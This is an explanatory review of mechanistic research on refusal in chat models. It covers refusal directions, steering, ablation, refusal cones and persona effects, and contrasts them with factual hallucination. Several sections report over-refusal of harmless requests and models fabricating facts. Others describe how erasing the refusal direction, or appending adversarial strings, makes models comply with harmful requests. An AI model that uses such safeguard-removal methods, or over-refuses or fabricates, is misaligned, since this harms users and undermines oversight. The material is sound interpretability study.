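# Refusal as a low-dimensional behaviour and factual knowledge spread across a model's weights

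## The argument and the concepts it uses

Chat models are language models that developers have trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Part of that training is meant to teach a model to decline requests that would help someone do harm, and to hold back when it doesn't have the fact the user wants. Developers have had more success with harmful requests than with missing facts. One proposed explanation is mechanistic, meaning it is based on the model's internal workings. According to this explanation, a single direction in the model's activations controls refusal, while factual knowledge is spread across its weights, so it is hard to teach the model the limits of its knowledge.

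A chat model may decline a harmful request, and it may give a false answer when asked about an obscure fact. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a refusal by Llama-3 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Asked to write a defamatory article about a US president's supposed heroin addiction, the model replied that it could not create such content and offered other help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the much larger DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A Llama model in the same paper gave the wrong title and year for his doctoral dissertation.

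The contrast is one of frequency. Chat models do sometimes decline factual questions they can't answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 about a non-existent basketball player named Wilson Brown, and it declined to answer. But Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) observe in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that even leading models still invent answers to simple factual questions when they have no search tool.

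### Weights, activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its reply one token at a time. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they then stay the same for every user and question. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular text, so they differ from one token to the next. Llama-3 8B has about eight billion weights, and its activation for one token at one layer is a vector (an ordered list) of 4,096 numbers.

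Nearly all current chat models are transformers, in which each token has a running activation vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{Attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) part works on each token separately, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, associate it with retrieving facts. Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes the stream as a shared memory that the layers keep updating.

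A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations. How far an activation extends along it is a single number, the projection, and that number can track a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by subtraction. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, averaged them again over harmless ones, and took the difference:

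$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Steering means adding a multiple of such a vector to the activations while the model runs. Ablation is the opposite operation, and removes whatever part of an activation $x$ lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ rescaled to length one. A toy case with two numbers in place of 4,096 shows the effect. If $\hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $x = (2,\ 1)$, the projection is 2, and ablation leaves $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, which does not extend along $\hat r$ at all. Everything in the activation at right angles to $\hat r$ survives unchanged.

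One direction and its multiples make up a one-dimensional subspace, two independent directions span a plane, and so on. Calling refusal low-dimensional means that a subspace with very few dimensions is enough to switch it on and off. This is a strong claim because the full space can hold so many directions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A model could therefore represent a very large number of properties with little interference between them.

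It is much less certain that models represent all concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues treat this idea, called the linear representation hypothesis, as an approximation that holds in some settings. Using refusal as their example, they also warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the model's only representation of it.

A layer's weights form matrices. A low-rank update is a small change to a matrix in the sense that it can be written with far fewer numbers than the matrix holds. For example, a rank-one change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes two vectors, or 8,192 numbers, while the matrix has nearly 16.8 million entries.

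### What a model learns, and where its knowledge ends

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and the result is a base model. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good replies. Chat models learn to refuse during fine-tuning. Facts seem to come mostly from pre-training. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) concludes from experiments that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use the facts it already has.

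Refusal is declining a request because it is harmful or against policy. Abstention is declining because the model lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. Papers do not always use the terms this way. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, counts any refusal to answer as abstention, even when the reason is harm, while Ferrando and colleagues call abstention "knowledge refusal". *Know2Guess* (2026), a test of models' factual limits, separates the two in its instructions, which offer one label for not knowing and another for a policy restriction. Because the same apologetic phrase can open either kind of reply, a method that searches replies for "I'm sorry" may count an abstention as a refusal.

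Fabrication is a false factual answer that the model presents as known. Most papers call it hallucination, but they differ on what that word covers. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods in general. Yona and colleagues would reserve it for confident errors, so a suitably hedged wrong answer would no longer count.

The knowledge boundary separates the facts a particular model can recall from those it cannot, and researchers have to find it by testing. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes a common method among those who train models to abstain, which places a question inside the boundary only if the model answers it correctly. Gekhman and colleagues used a finer test on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They posed each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected the model's top answer and 16 random samples for each set. A question counted as unknown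 only if all of these answers were wrong. For "Who founded Science of Mind?", the top answer was right every time. For "Where is Benedict located?", the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, the right answer. They found that 36% of the questions were unknown and 24% were reliably known. The model answered the other 40% correctly only some of the time, so the boundary looks more like a wide band than a line.

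The knowledge boundary also differs between models, so another model may well know where Benedict is. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes what a given model happens not to know from what is unknown to every model. Invented names are convenient test material because no model can know the birthday of a player who never existed, so a researcher can be sure of the right response without first examining the model. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses non-existent concepts in this way and presents evidence that models treat them much as they treat rare real ones.

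### Detection and declining

Refusal and abstention each have two parts, detection and declining. Something in the model first has to detect that the case calls for a "no", and the model then has to produce it. Either part can fail on its own.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on refusal, from a study of three open chat models. The researchers extracted a direction for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, and one for refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. They then took harmless requests and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer is "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction pushed the models towards "Yes", while steering along the refusal direction left the "No" in place. Steering can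 therefore make a model decline without changing the judgement of harm that normally comes first. Over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, can arise in the same way. In the over-refusals the study examined, activations at the end of the request mostly still grouped with those for harmless requests.

Abstention seems to divide similarly, into detecting that a name is unfamiliar and declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues searched Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features responded almost exclusively to names about which the model could recall facts, and others to names about which it could not. These features already existed in the base model, before fine-tuning taught it to decline, and they influenced whether the chat model abstained. A fabricated answer about an unknown person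 therefore has at least two possible causes: the model may have failed to detect that the name was unfamiliar, or it may have detected this and answered anyway.

### The argument in six steps

The parts of the argument come from separate lines of research. Assembled, it runs as follows.

1. One direction controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues report this for 13 open chat models.
2. A small change to the model therefore suffices to install refusal. Fine-tuning only has to make harmful requests move the activations along that direction, and a low-rank update might be enough.
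3. Factual knowledge is spread across the weights. One person's birthplace gives no clue to another's, so a model has to store such facts piece by piece, and no single direction could hold them.
4. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, meaning facts that the model did not know after pre-training, increases fabrication, as Gekhman and colleagues found.
5. Knowledge boundaries are therefore hard to instil. An example that supplies a fact the model lacks trains it to state things it has no basis for. An example that supplies "I don't know" is right only for a model that really does lack the fact.
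6. So harmlessness is easier to train than truthfulness.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are empirical claims that can each be tested by experiment. The others are inferences, and each can fail even if the findings behind it are sound. Step 2, for instance, is an inference from how a trained model controls refusal to how much training it took to learn to do so. Step 5 is an inference from the harm done by one kind of training example to the difficulty of a task for which developers might choose quite different examples.

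Yona and colleagues reach a conclusion close to steps 5 and 6 by a different argument. They share the worry about labels, because a data set of "I don't know" answers is static while the model's knowledge keeps changing during training, so a label can be wrong by the time the model learns from it. But their main reason is a conjecture that models lack the internal signal to separate their true answers from their errors. They cite work in which models learned to confess to intentional safety violations but not to hallucinations. On that view, hallucinations, unlike safety problems, are more than faults of behaviour. This argument doesn't depend on how the weights store facts, so their conclusion could stand even if step 3 failed.

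### Three unstated comparisons

Step 1 is about activations and step 3 is about weights, and a thing can be compact in one while it is diffuse in the other. The position of a request along the refusal direction at some middle layer is a sum of contributions from the layers below, so a great many weights may help produce that one number. Conversely, facts that occupy many weights may still produce a simple activation, as with the features for familiar names in Gemma 2. A fair comparison would count the same thing for both behaviours, either how many weights must change to install refusal and abstention or how many directions control each. Arditi and colleagues connect the two levels by proving that ablating a direction from the activations is equivalent to a rank-one change in every matrix that writes to the residual stream. That result covers the removal of refusal, but does not establish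 how much of the network is involved in recognising harm.

The argument also compares a behaviour with a body of content. Refusal is roughly one response to a great many inputs, whereas factual knowledge consists of a great many responses, each right for only a few inputs, so it would be surprising if both took up the same amount of space in a model. It is more natural to compare refusal with abstention, which is also roughly one response to many inputs, and to compare factual knowledge with what a model has learned about harm, such as which substances are poisonous and which phrases amount to a threat. This part of the refusal mechanism may be much less uniform than the refusal it produces. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied across risk categories, while refusal directions were more alike.

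Finally, storing facts is different from knowing which facts one has. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) calls the latter metacognitive knowledge and warns against inferring it from a drop in errors. A search tool, for example, reduces a model's mistakes without changing its capacity to assess its own knowledge. Yona and colleagues argue that most recent gains in factual accuracy have come from models that hold more facts, with little improvement in their awareness of the limits of their knowledge. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs, yet such a model has no awareness of those limits at all. Confidence that is right on average is not enough either. Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly but is useless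 for picking out the wrong answers. Step 3 concerns the store of facts and step 5 concerns awareness of its limits, so inferring step 5 from step 3 requires the further premise that a model could identify the limits of its knowledge only by means of something as scattered as the knowledge itself.

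## Intervention experiments on refusal: whether one direction is enough

The claim that one direction controls refusal comes from experiments in which researchers alter a model's activations and then read its replies. Correlation alone would prove little, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones in vocabulary and tone as well as intent, and each of these differences could appear in the activations without affecting the reply. But if adding a direction makes a model refuse, and erasing it stops the refusals, then the direction does influence refusal.

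### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Some of the developers had used example replies to teach their models to refuse, and others had used comparisons between better and worse replies, so no single training method could explain a result shared across the models.

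For each model they averaged the activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and set aside another 32 of each to choose between candidate directions. The harmful requests came from several public test sets and included phishing, trespass and cheating in online exams. The harmless ones were everyday instructions, such as describing two benefits of going to college.

Each token position and layer gives its own pair of averages, so there are many possible directions. The researchers looked only at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the end of the request and the start of the reply. By that point the model has read the whole request and is about to answer. For each such position $i$ and each layer $l$ they computed

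$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

where $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation for request $t$. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such positions, which makes 160 candidate vectors.

For each model, they then chose the candidate vector whose erasure most reduced refusal of the held-out harmful requests, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and erasing it barely changed the model's output on those requests. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction that close to the output might only promote or block a particular first word, such as the "I" of "I cannot". The chosen vectors came from quite different depths, about a quarter of the way through the layers in Llama-2 70B and more than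 three quarters of the way in Qwen 72B.

This procedure selects a vector for how well it controls refusal, so the vector should do well on the requests used to select it. But the search succeeded in all 13 models, and the chosen vectors also worked on requests that were not used to select them.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that each activation held only two numbers. A model reads two harmful requests, with activations $(3, 6)$ and $(5, 4)$, and two harmless ones, with activations $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$. Then

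$$\mu = (4,\ 5), \qquad \nu = (1,\ 1), \qquad r = \mu - \nu = (3,\ 4)$$

The vector $r$ has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the unit vector $\hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. The harmful requests have projections of 6.6 and 6.2 along this direction, and the harmless ones have projections of 1.6 and 1.2.

Suppose a new harmless request has the activation $(2, 1)$, whose projection is 2. Adding $r$ gives $(5, 5)$, whose projection is 7, higher than that of either harmful request. Its position along the line at right angles to $\hat r$ stays at −1. Steering has therefore moved the request into the harmful range along $\hat r$ and left the rest of its activation unchanged. If the rest encodes the topic, a question about yoga is still represented as being about yoga after steering.

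The subtraction always yields exactly one vector, however the requests are arranged. Suppose requests about fraud sit at $(6, 0)$, hateful requests at $(0, 6)$ and harmless ones at $(0, 0)$. With equal numbers of the two harmful kinds, the harmful average is $(3, 3)$, and so is $r$. Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here the fraud and hate directions have a cosine of 0 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with $r$. Nobody could tell from $r$ alone that the requests included two kinds of harm. So even when the method finds a direction that controls refusal, it cannot show that refusal has no other dimensions.

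### Adding and erasing it

To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, Arditi and colleagues added the chosen vector while each model answered 100 harmless instructions. Models that had rarely refused such requests began refusing them. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally listed flexibility, strength and relief from back pain. With the vector added, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous and that nobody should attempt the poses without proper guidance.

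The size of the effect varied between models. During selection, the researchers measured the odds that a reply would begin with one of the model's usual refusal openings. On the held-out harmless requests, the vector raised the geometric mean of these odds to roughly 2,000 to 1 in Llama-3 8B, but only to about even in Llama-3 70B.

The opposite experiment tests whether refusal needs the direction. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction throughout each model lowered refusal rates and led the models to produce unsafe answers. The researchers searched the replies for typical refusal phrases. Because this search can't distinguish a useful answer from nonsense, they also used a separate model to classify the replies as safe or unsafe.

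Results varied more in a further test on 159 harmful requests. Llama-2 models come with a default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Theirs contains safety guidelines. Erasing the direction from the 70B model led to harmful answers in only 4.4% of cases with this prompt, compared with 62.9% without it. In the Qwen models, the prompt made little difference. Further analysis suggested that the prompt's content did not fully explain the Llama-2 result, which is hard to reconcile with the view that refusal always depends on this one direction.

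Some strings of apparently meaningless text get models to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it, without any intervention in the activations. In Qwen 1.8B, one string reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads (parallel units within the attention part of a layer) that contributed most to the direction normally drew on the text of the request, but switched to the string when it was added. This is evidence that the direction matters in ordinary use, although it comes from a single string and the smallest of the 13 models.

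Erasing the direction left most other abilities intact. On tests of general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic word problems, all the models except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B stayed within the margin of error of their original scores. But accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The test includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which Arditi and colleagues think are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

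A good part of this drop came from the way the direction was found and had little to do with refusal itself, which weakens the case that harmlessness and truthfulness share some machinery. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, which improves a candidate direction in small steps, and penalised any direction whose erasure changed the replies to harmless requests. Erasing these directions stopped refusals about as well as erasing the difference-in-means direction, and the average drop in TruthfulQA score was 40% smaller. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, fell from 61.1% to 52.8% with the difference-in-means direction erased and to 56.7% with the optimised one erased.

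Arditi and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They describe the work as an existence proof and say that their method of extracting the direction relies on heuristics and is probably not the best one. They warn that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models, and that each of their measures of a model's coherence has flaws. They also leave open what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or erasing it, and the direction might equally represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name.

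### What steering changes

The meaning of the direction matters because steering along it could affect either how well a model detects harmful requests or how readily it declines requests. If steering improved detection, the model would refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of steering three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, along 11 different refusal directions. Each model had its own test set of 100 harmful requests that it should refuse and 100 harmless ones that it should answer. Before steering, the model had got 50 right and 50 wrong in each half, so its refusal rate started at 50% on both. At the reported steering strengths, most combinations of model and direction produced refusal rates above 90% on both halves. The two rates never differed by more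 than seven percentage points in any of the 33 combinations, and overall accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%.

Part of this is arithmetic, because a model that refuses everything scores exactly 50% on such a set. But the two rates also rose together at weaker strengths, before the model refused nearly every request. The worked example suggests why. Steering adds the same vector to every request, so every projection onto the direction rises by the same amount, and a harmless request that ranked above a harmful one still does. Later layers could respond differently to the two groups, but the measurements show no sign of this. Steering makes the model more likely to refuse without improving its ability to tell which requests it should refuse.

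That still leaves two explanations for a refusal under steering. The vector might trigger the refusal directly, or it might change the model's assessment of the request, so that the model refuses because it now treats yoga as dangerous. The reply about yoga fits both explanations, since a model that has begun to refuse may then generate a reason for refusing.

Zhao and colleagues tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal by using a separate direction for each. With each direction applied at its best layer, the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 8B refuse harmless requests 94% of the time, and the refusal direction 100%. In Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction. Although both directions can cause refusals, they have little in common geometrically, with an average cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the activations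 of requests that the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of requests it accepted had an average of −0.14.

Their test with the appended question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" also covered harmful requests, for which the right answer is yes. Steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not. Together with the results on harmless requests, this shows that the refusal direction is not simply the model's representation of harm.

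The test is weaker evidence that refusal steering leaves the model's judgement of harm intact. Steering towards refusal pushes the model towards "No", which it would answer after a harmless request anyway, and the reverse push favours the affirmative answer it would already give after a harmful one. The answers could therefore stay the same even if the judgement had changed. The test would have exposed a strong effect on that judgement but could miss a small one.

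Another observation fits the idea that refusal forms late in the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues left out the markers that follow the user's request, Llama-3 8B refused 58.9% of harmful requests, down from 96.0%. The refusal rates of the other two models fell by 14 to 17 points. The requests themselves were unchanged, so the models seem to compute much of the decision to refuse while processing those last few tokens.

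Detection can also fail, however. The researchers built a classifier that reads a model's judgement of harm from its activations at the end of the request. It correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of wrongly refused harmless requests, depending on the model, which fits the view that most over-refusals are faults in declining rather than in detecting harm. Among harmful requests that the models had accepted, it recognised 93.9% as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama-3 8B and 54.6% in Qwen2. So in Llama-3 8B and Qwen2, more than four in ten of these failures happened without a clear signal of harm for the declining part to act on.

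Joad and colleagues computed a direction from harmless requests alone, by subtracting the average activation of those the model had answered from the average of those it had wrongly refused. The average cosine between this direction and the usual refusal direction was about 0.10 in the largest comparison and 0.39 against directions built from a separate test set. Both directions contrast refusals with answers, so they should nearly coincide if the usual one represented only declining. The usual direction therefore seems to contain a good deal that is specific to harmful requests. However, Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused harmless requests did group with refused harmful ones at the last token of the prompt. The disagreement may be due to the different models, the slightly different token positions, or the scarcity of wrongly refused requests. The safest reading is that adding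 the vector makes a model decline, but that the vector produced by the subtraction represents both declining and some of the content of the declined requests.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The 128 harmful requests used to compute each of the original directions were all unsafe in some way. Chat models also refuse requests that are too vague, that call for something the model can't do, or that treat the model as a person with a body. Joad and colleagues drew on four public data sets to define 11 categories. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two involve the limits of what a model can do, two involve incomplete or unanswerable requests, and the last comes from a test of over-refusal. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 requests of each kind.

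The resulting directions had typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Small samples can't explain these differences, because directions from fresh sets of 32 requests in the same category were almost identical, with average cosines above 0.95. The directions also grouped sensibly, with the safety categories clustered together, apart from those about capability and missing information.

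Steering with any of the 11 directions raised refusal and over-refusal in much the same way, but erasing them revealed this variety. The researchers erased one direction at a time and counted how many previously refused requests the model now answered. They also tried a mixed direction, computed from requests drawn in turn from all 11 categories.

| Model | Single directions, lowest to highest | Single directions, median | Mixed direction |
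|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14.1% | 1.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 14.1–39.1% | 19.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.9–73.5% | 6.5% | 87.1% |

*Share of previously refused requests that the model answered after erasure, as reported by Joad and colleagues; the medians are calculated from their figures.*

A mixture should transfer better because it is closer to each category's direction than those directions are to one another. If every pair among the 11 directions had a cosine of 0.5, for example, their average would have a cosine of 0.74 with each of them. Erasing one category's direction would then leave 87% of the length of any other, while erasing the average would leave 67%. That difference could explain a jump from 1.3% to 81.1% in Gemma only if refusal collapses quite suddenly once the signal falls below some level.

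These figures can be reconciled with the original result, in which one direction was enough for Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. The harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues averaged came from several collections and covered many kinds of harm, so their vector was already something of a mixture. The newer paper's own results are harder to reconcile with each other. Joad and colleagues report that erasing the direction for general safety made safety refusals collapse and left 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories. But on the common set of requests, erasing that same direction changed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals and 14.1% of Llama's. A mixed direction transfers much better than most single ones in all three models, but the exact sizes of the effects deserve some caution.

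The directions differed most in the wording of the refusals they produced. For example, Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady. When steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal anything. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it didn't understand and asked for more context. With most of the safety directions, it called the theft illegal or immoral. To check whether these examples were typical, the researchers had a language model sort 25 steered replies per direction by the reason given. In Gemma, every refusal with the first direction cited the model's limitations, and 76% of those with the second cited a lack of clarity. The pattern was much weaker in Llama-3 8B, where the first direction most often led to refusals on safety grounds.

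Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for an explanation in Gemma and Llama. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. A small core of features ranked highly across the categories, while a longer tail, including features linked to legal disclaimers, belonged to only one or a few. Steering with a category's ten highest-ranked features reproduced the joint rise in refusal and over-refusal, while random features had much weaker and less regular effects. The leading features also closely reconstructed the category directions, with average cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97. The 11 directions therefore appear to be different combinations of partly shared features. Because the analysis covers only the point just before the reply begins, it may overstate how much the categories share earlier,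 while the model is still interpreting the request.

### Cones of refusal directions

A different challenge concerns safety refusals alone. Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether several directions at right angles to each other could all control them. Their search looked for sets of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

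A refusal cone is the set of all combinations of some basis vectors with non-negative multipliers, where every combination except zero would induce refusal when added and stop it when erased. The multipliers can't be negative because a negative multiple of a refusal direction would push towards compliance. With one basis vector the cone is a single direction, and with two it is a wedge.

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. It tested each cone by trying 256 directions drawn from it at random. As the number of dimensions grew, more of these directions worked poorly, and the decline was faster in small models. For Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. These results count against a single direction, but they are largely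 consistent with the broader claim that refusal is low-dimensional, since five is still tiny compared with the 1,536 dimensions of the smallest Qwen model in the study.

Two perpendicular directions need not be independent. Erasing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but it can still affect the other in later layers because those layers are not linear. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, under which two directions count as independent only if erasing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer.

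Several directions nearly met even this condition and still controlled refusal, although each additional one the search found was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these directions at once stopped more refusals, and erasing four or more worked better than erasing the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers did not help in the same way. The researchers conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

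The test results do not require that conclusion. Suppose a model's later layers add two numbers in the activation, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 4. A harmful request at $(3, 3)$ has a total of 6, so the model refuses. Erasing the first number leaves $(0, 3)$, with a total of 3, and the model complies. Erasing the second does the same. Adding $(5, 0)$ or $(0, 5)$ to a harmless request at $(0, 0)$ raises the total to 5, so the model refuses. Both directions pass both tests, and so does every direction in the wedge between them. Erasing one number leaves the other unchanged, and erasing both has a larger effect than erasing either. This model has a two-dimensional cone and two independent refusal directions, but it decides whether to refuse using only the total.

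The toy model also shows how one direction can control refusal without refusal being represented in one dimension. An experimenter who tried only $(5, 0)$ would correctly find that one direction was enough to cause refusal and that erasing it was enough to stop it, even though the information behind the refusal occupied two dimensions. Arditi and colleagues established that one direction can control refusal in their models. It doesn't follow that refusal is represented in one dimension, and the work on cones and on categories of refusal makes that unlikely. Most of these results would fit a plausible arrangement in which a number of signals about the content of a request feed into something close to a common decision.

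The search has a weakness that its designers partly acknowledge. They optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding quite different mechanisms. Those replies came from models steered with the original difference-in-means direction, so the new directions were in effect trained to imitate the original. The number of directions they found is therefore hard to interpret as the number the model itself uses.

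A single direction may control refusal only in some models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026), erasing one direction largely stopped refusal in the smaller Qwen 3 reasoning models but had little effect in those with 8 and 14 billion weights, regardless of which of several methods was used to find the direction.

### Persona

The rival directions discussed so far all came from refusals or judgements of harm. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, instead derived a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting a model's activations under instructions to be compliant with those under opposite instructions. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama-3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B. If compliance were simply the reverse of refusal, these values would be close to −1.

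Steering along the persona direction nevertheless cut the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% in the Llama model and from 69.0% to 31.9% in the Qwen model. But the researchers classed 56% of the steered Llama model's replies as degenerate, meaning incoherent or otherwise broken, and 42% as real compliance. None of the 11 conditions in their main comparison added a random vector of the same strength, so it is hard to say how much of the drop is due to persona and how much to strong steering disrupting the model.

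Zhong and Li argue that persona acts late, on the expression of a refusal that the model has already computed. Adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer than the persona vector did not restore Llama's refusals. Adding it later restored them to 42.8%, or to 65.5% when they added it at two layers. Removing the persona direction restored refusal to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. Zhong and Li regard this as their strongest evidence, but they removed the persona direction at the same layer where they had just added it, so the removal largely cancelled the addition. Removing it two layers later, which still restored refusal to 85.9%, is more informative because the added vector had by then had some opportunity to affect other parts of the activation.

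The experiments cover only two models of similar size, and the persona direction points slightly away from refusal, an effect that strong steering would magnify. If the result holds up, a model can detect harm and form the usual signal to refuse, yet still comply because of something that neither the harmfulness nor the refusal direction measures. Training a model to refuse reliably would then also involve the character it adopts in conversation, which the single-direction account leaves out.

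## Training experiments on refusal: how little is needed

The intervention experiments altered models that developers had already trained to refuse. The claim that this training must have been easy is an inference from those experiments. "Easy" can mean that few weights have to change or that few training examples are enough, and the single-direction result is mainly relevant to how many weights have to change.

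### From one direction to a small change in the weights

Take a matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, and let $x$ be its input. A rank-one change adds the product of two vectors, $u$ and $v$:

$$W' = W + u v^{\top}, \qquad W'x = Wx + (v \cdot x)\,u$$

The vector $v$ determines which inputs the change responds to, and the change can only add a multiple of $u$ to the layer's output. If $u$ is the refusal direction, and $v \cdot x$ is large for harmful requests and near zero for all others, the change pushes the model towards refusing harmful requests and has almost no effect on other requests.

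Suppose the input has two numbers and the first marks harm, so a harmful request is $(1, 2)$ and a harmless one is $(0, 2)$. With $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (3, 4)$, the change adds $(3, 4)$ to the output for the harmful request and nothing to the output for the harmless one.

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, $u$ and $v$ together hold 1/2,048 as many numbers as the matrix. A change of rank $r$ takes $r$ times as many, so even rank 16 needs less than 1% as many numbers as the matrix. This is why it seems that a behaviour controlled by a single direction could be installed by training very few numbers.

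The toy case works only because the input already contains a number that marks harm. If both requests arrived as $(0, 2)$, no choice of $v$ could separate them, so the change would affect both or neither. The count therefore includes what the model needs to decline a request, but not what it needs to detect harm. The count also doesn't determine how many examples training needs, because $v$ itself has 4,096 entries and training has to find suitable values for them from the examples.

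### What safety training changes inside a model

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial language to measure the change that safety fine-tuning makes. Every input combined a task with material to perform it on, and only certain combinations counted as unsafe, just as "design a bomb" is harmful but "design a cycle" is not. They trained a small transformer to carry out the tasks, then fine-tuned it to output a single "null" token, which stood for a refusal, whenever the combination was unsafe.

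They then subtracted the old weights from the new ones and split the difference into rank-one pieces:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece has the same form as the change in the toy case, with $\sigma_i$ as its strength. In the late layers they examined, a few pieces were enough to account for the effect. These pieces responded mainly to unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. Their outputs lay mostly in directions that the original matrix hardly used. Safety training had therefore added a small, specialised component and left the matrix's other behaviour mostly unchanged.

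Safety training also changed the activations unevenly. Afterwards, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, while the leading direction among safe inputs accounted for 12%. The researchers also multiplied $\Delta W$ by different factors before adding it back. Larger factors separated safe from unsafe inputs more strongly, and factors above 1 made their weakest training method more robust while preserving performance on safe inputs.

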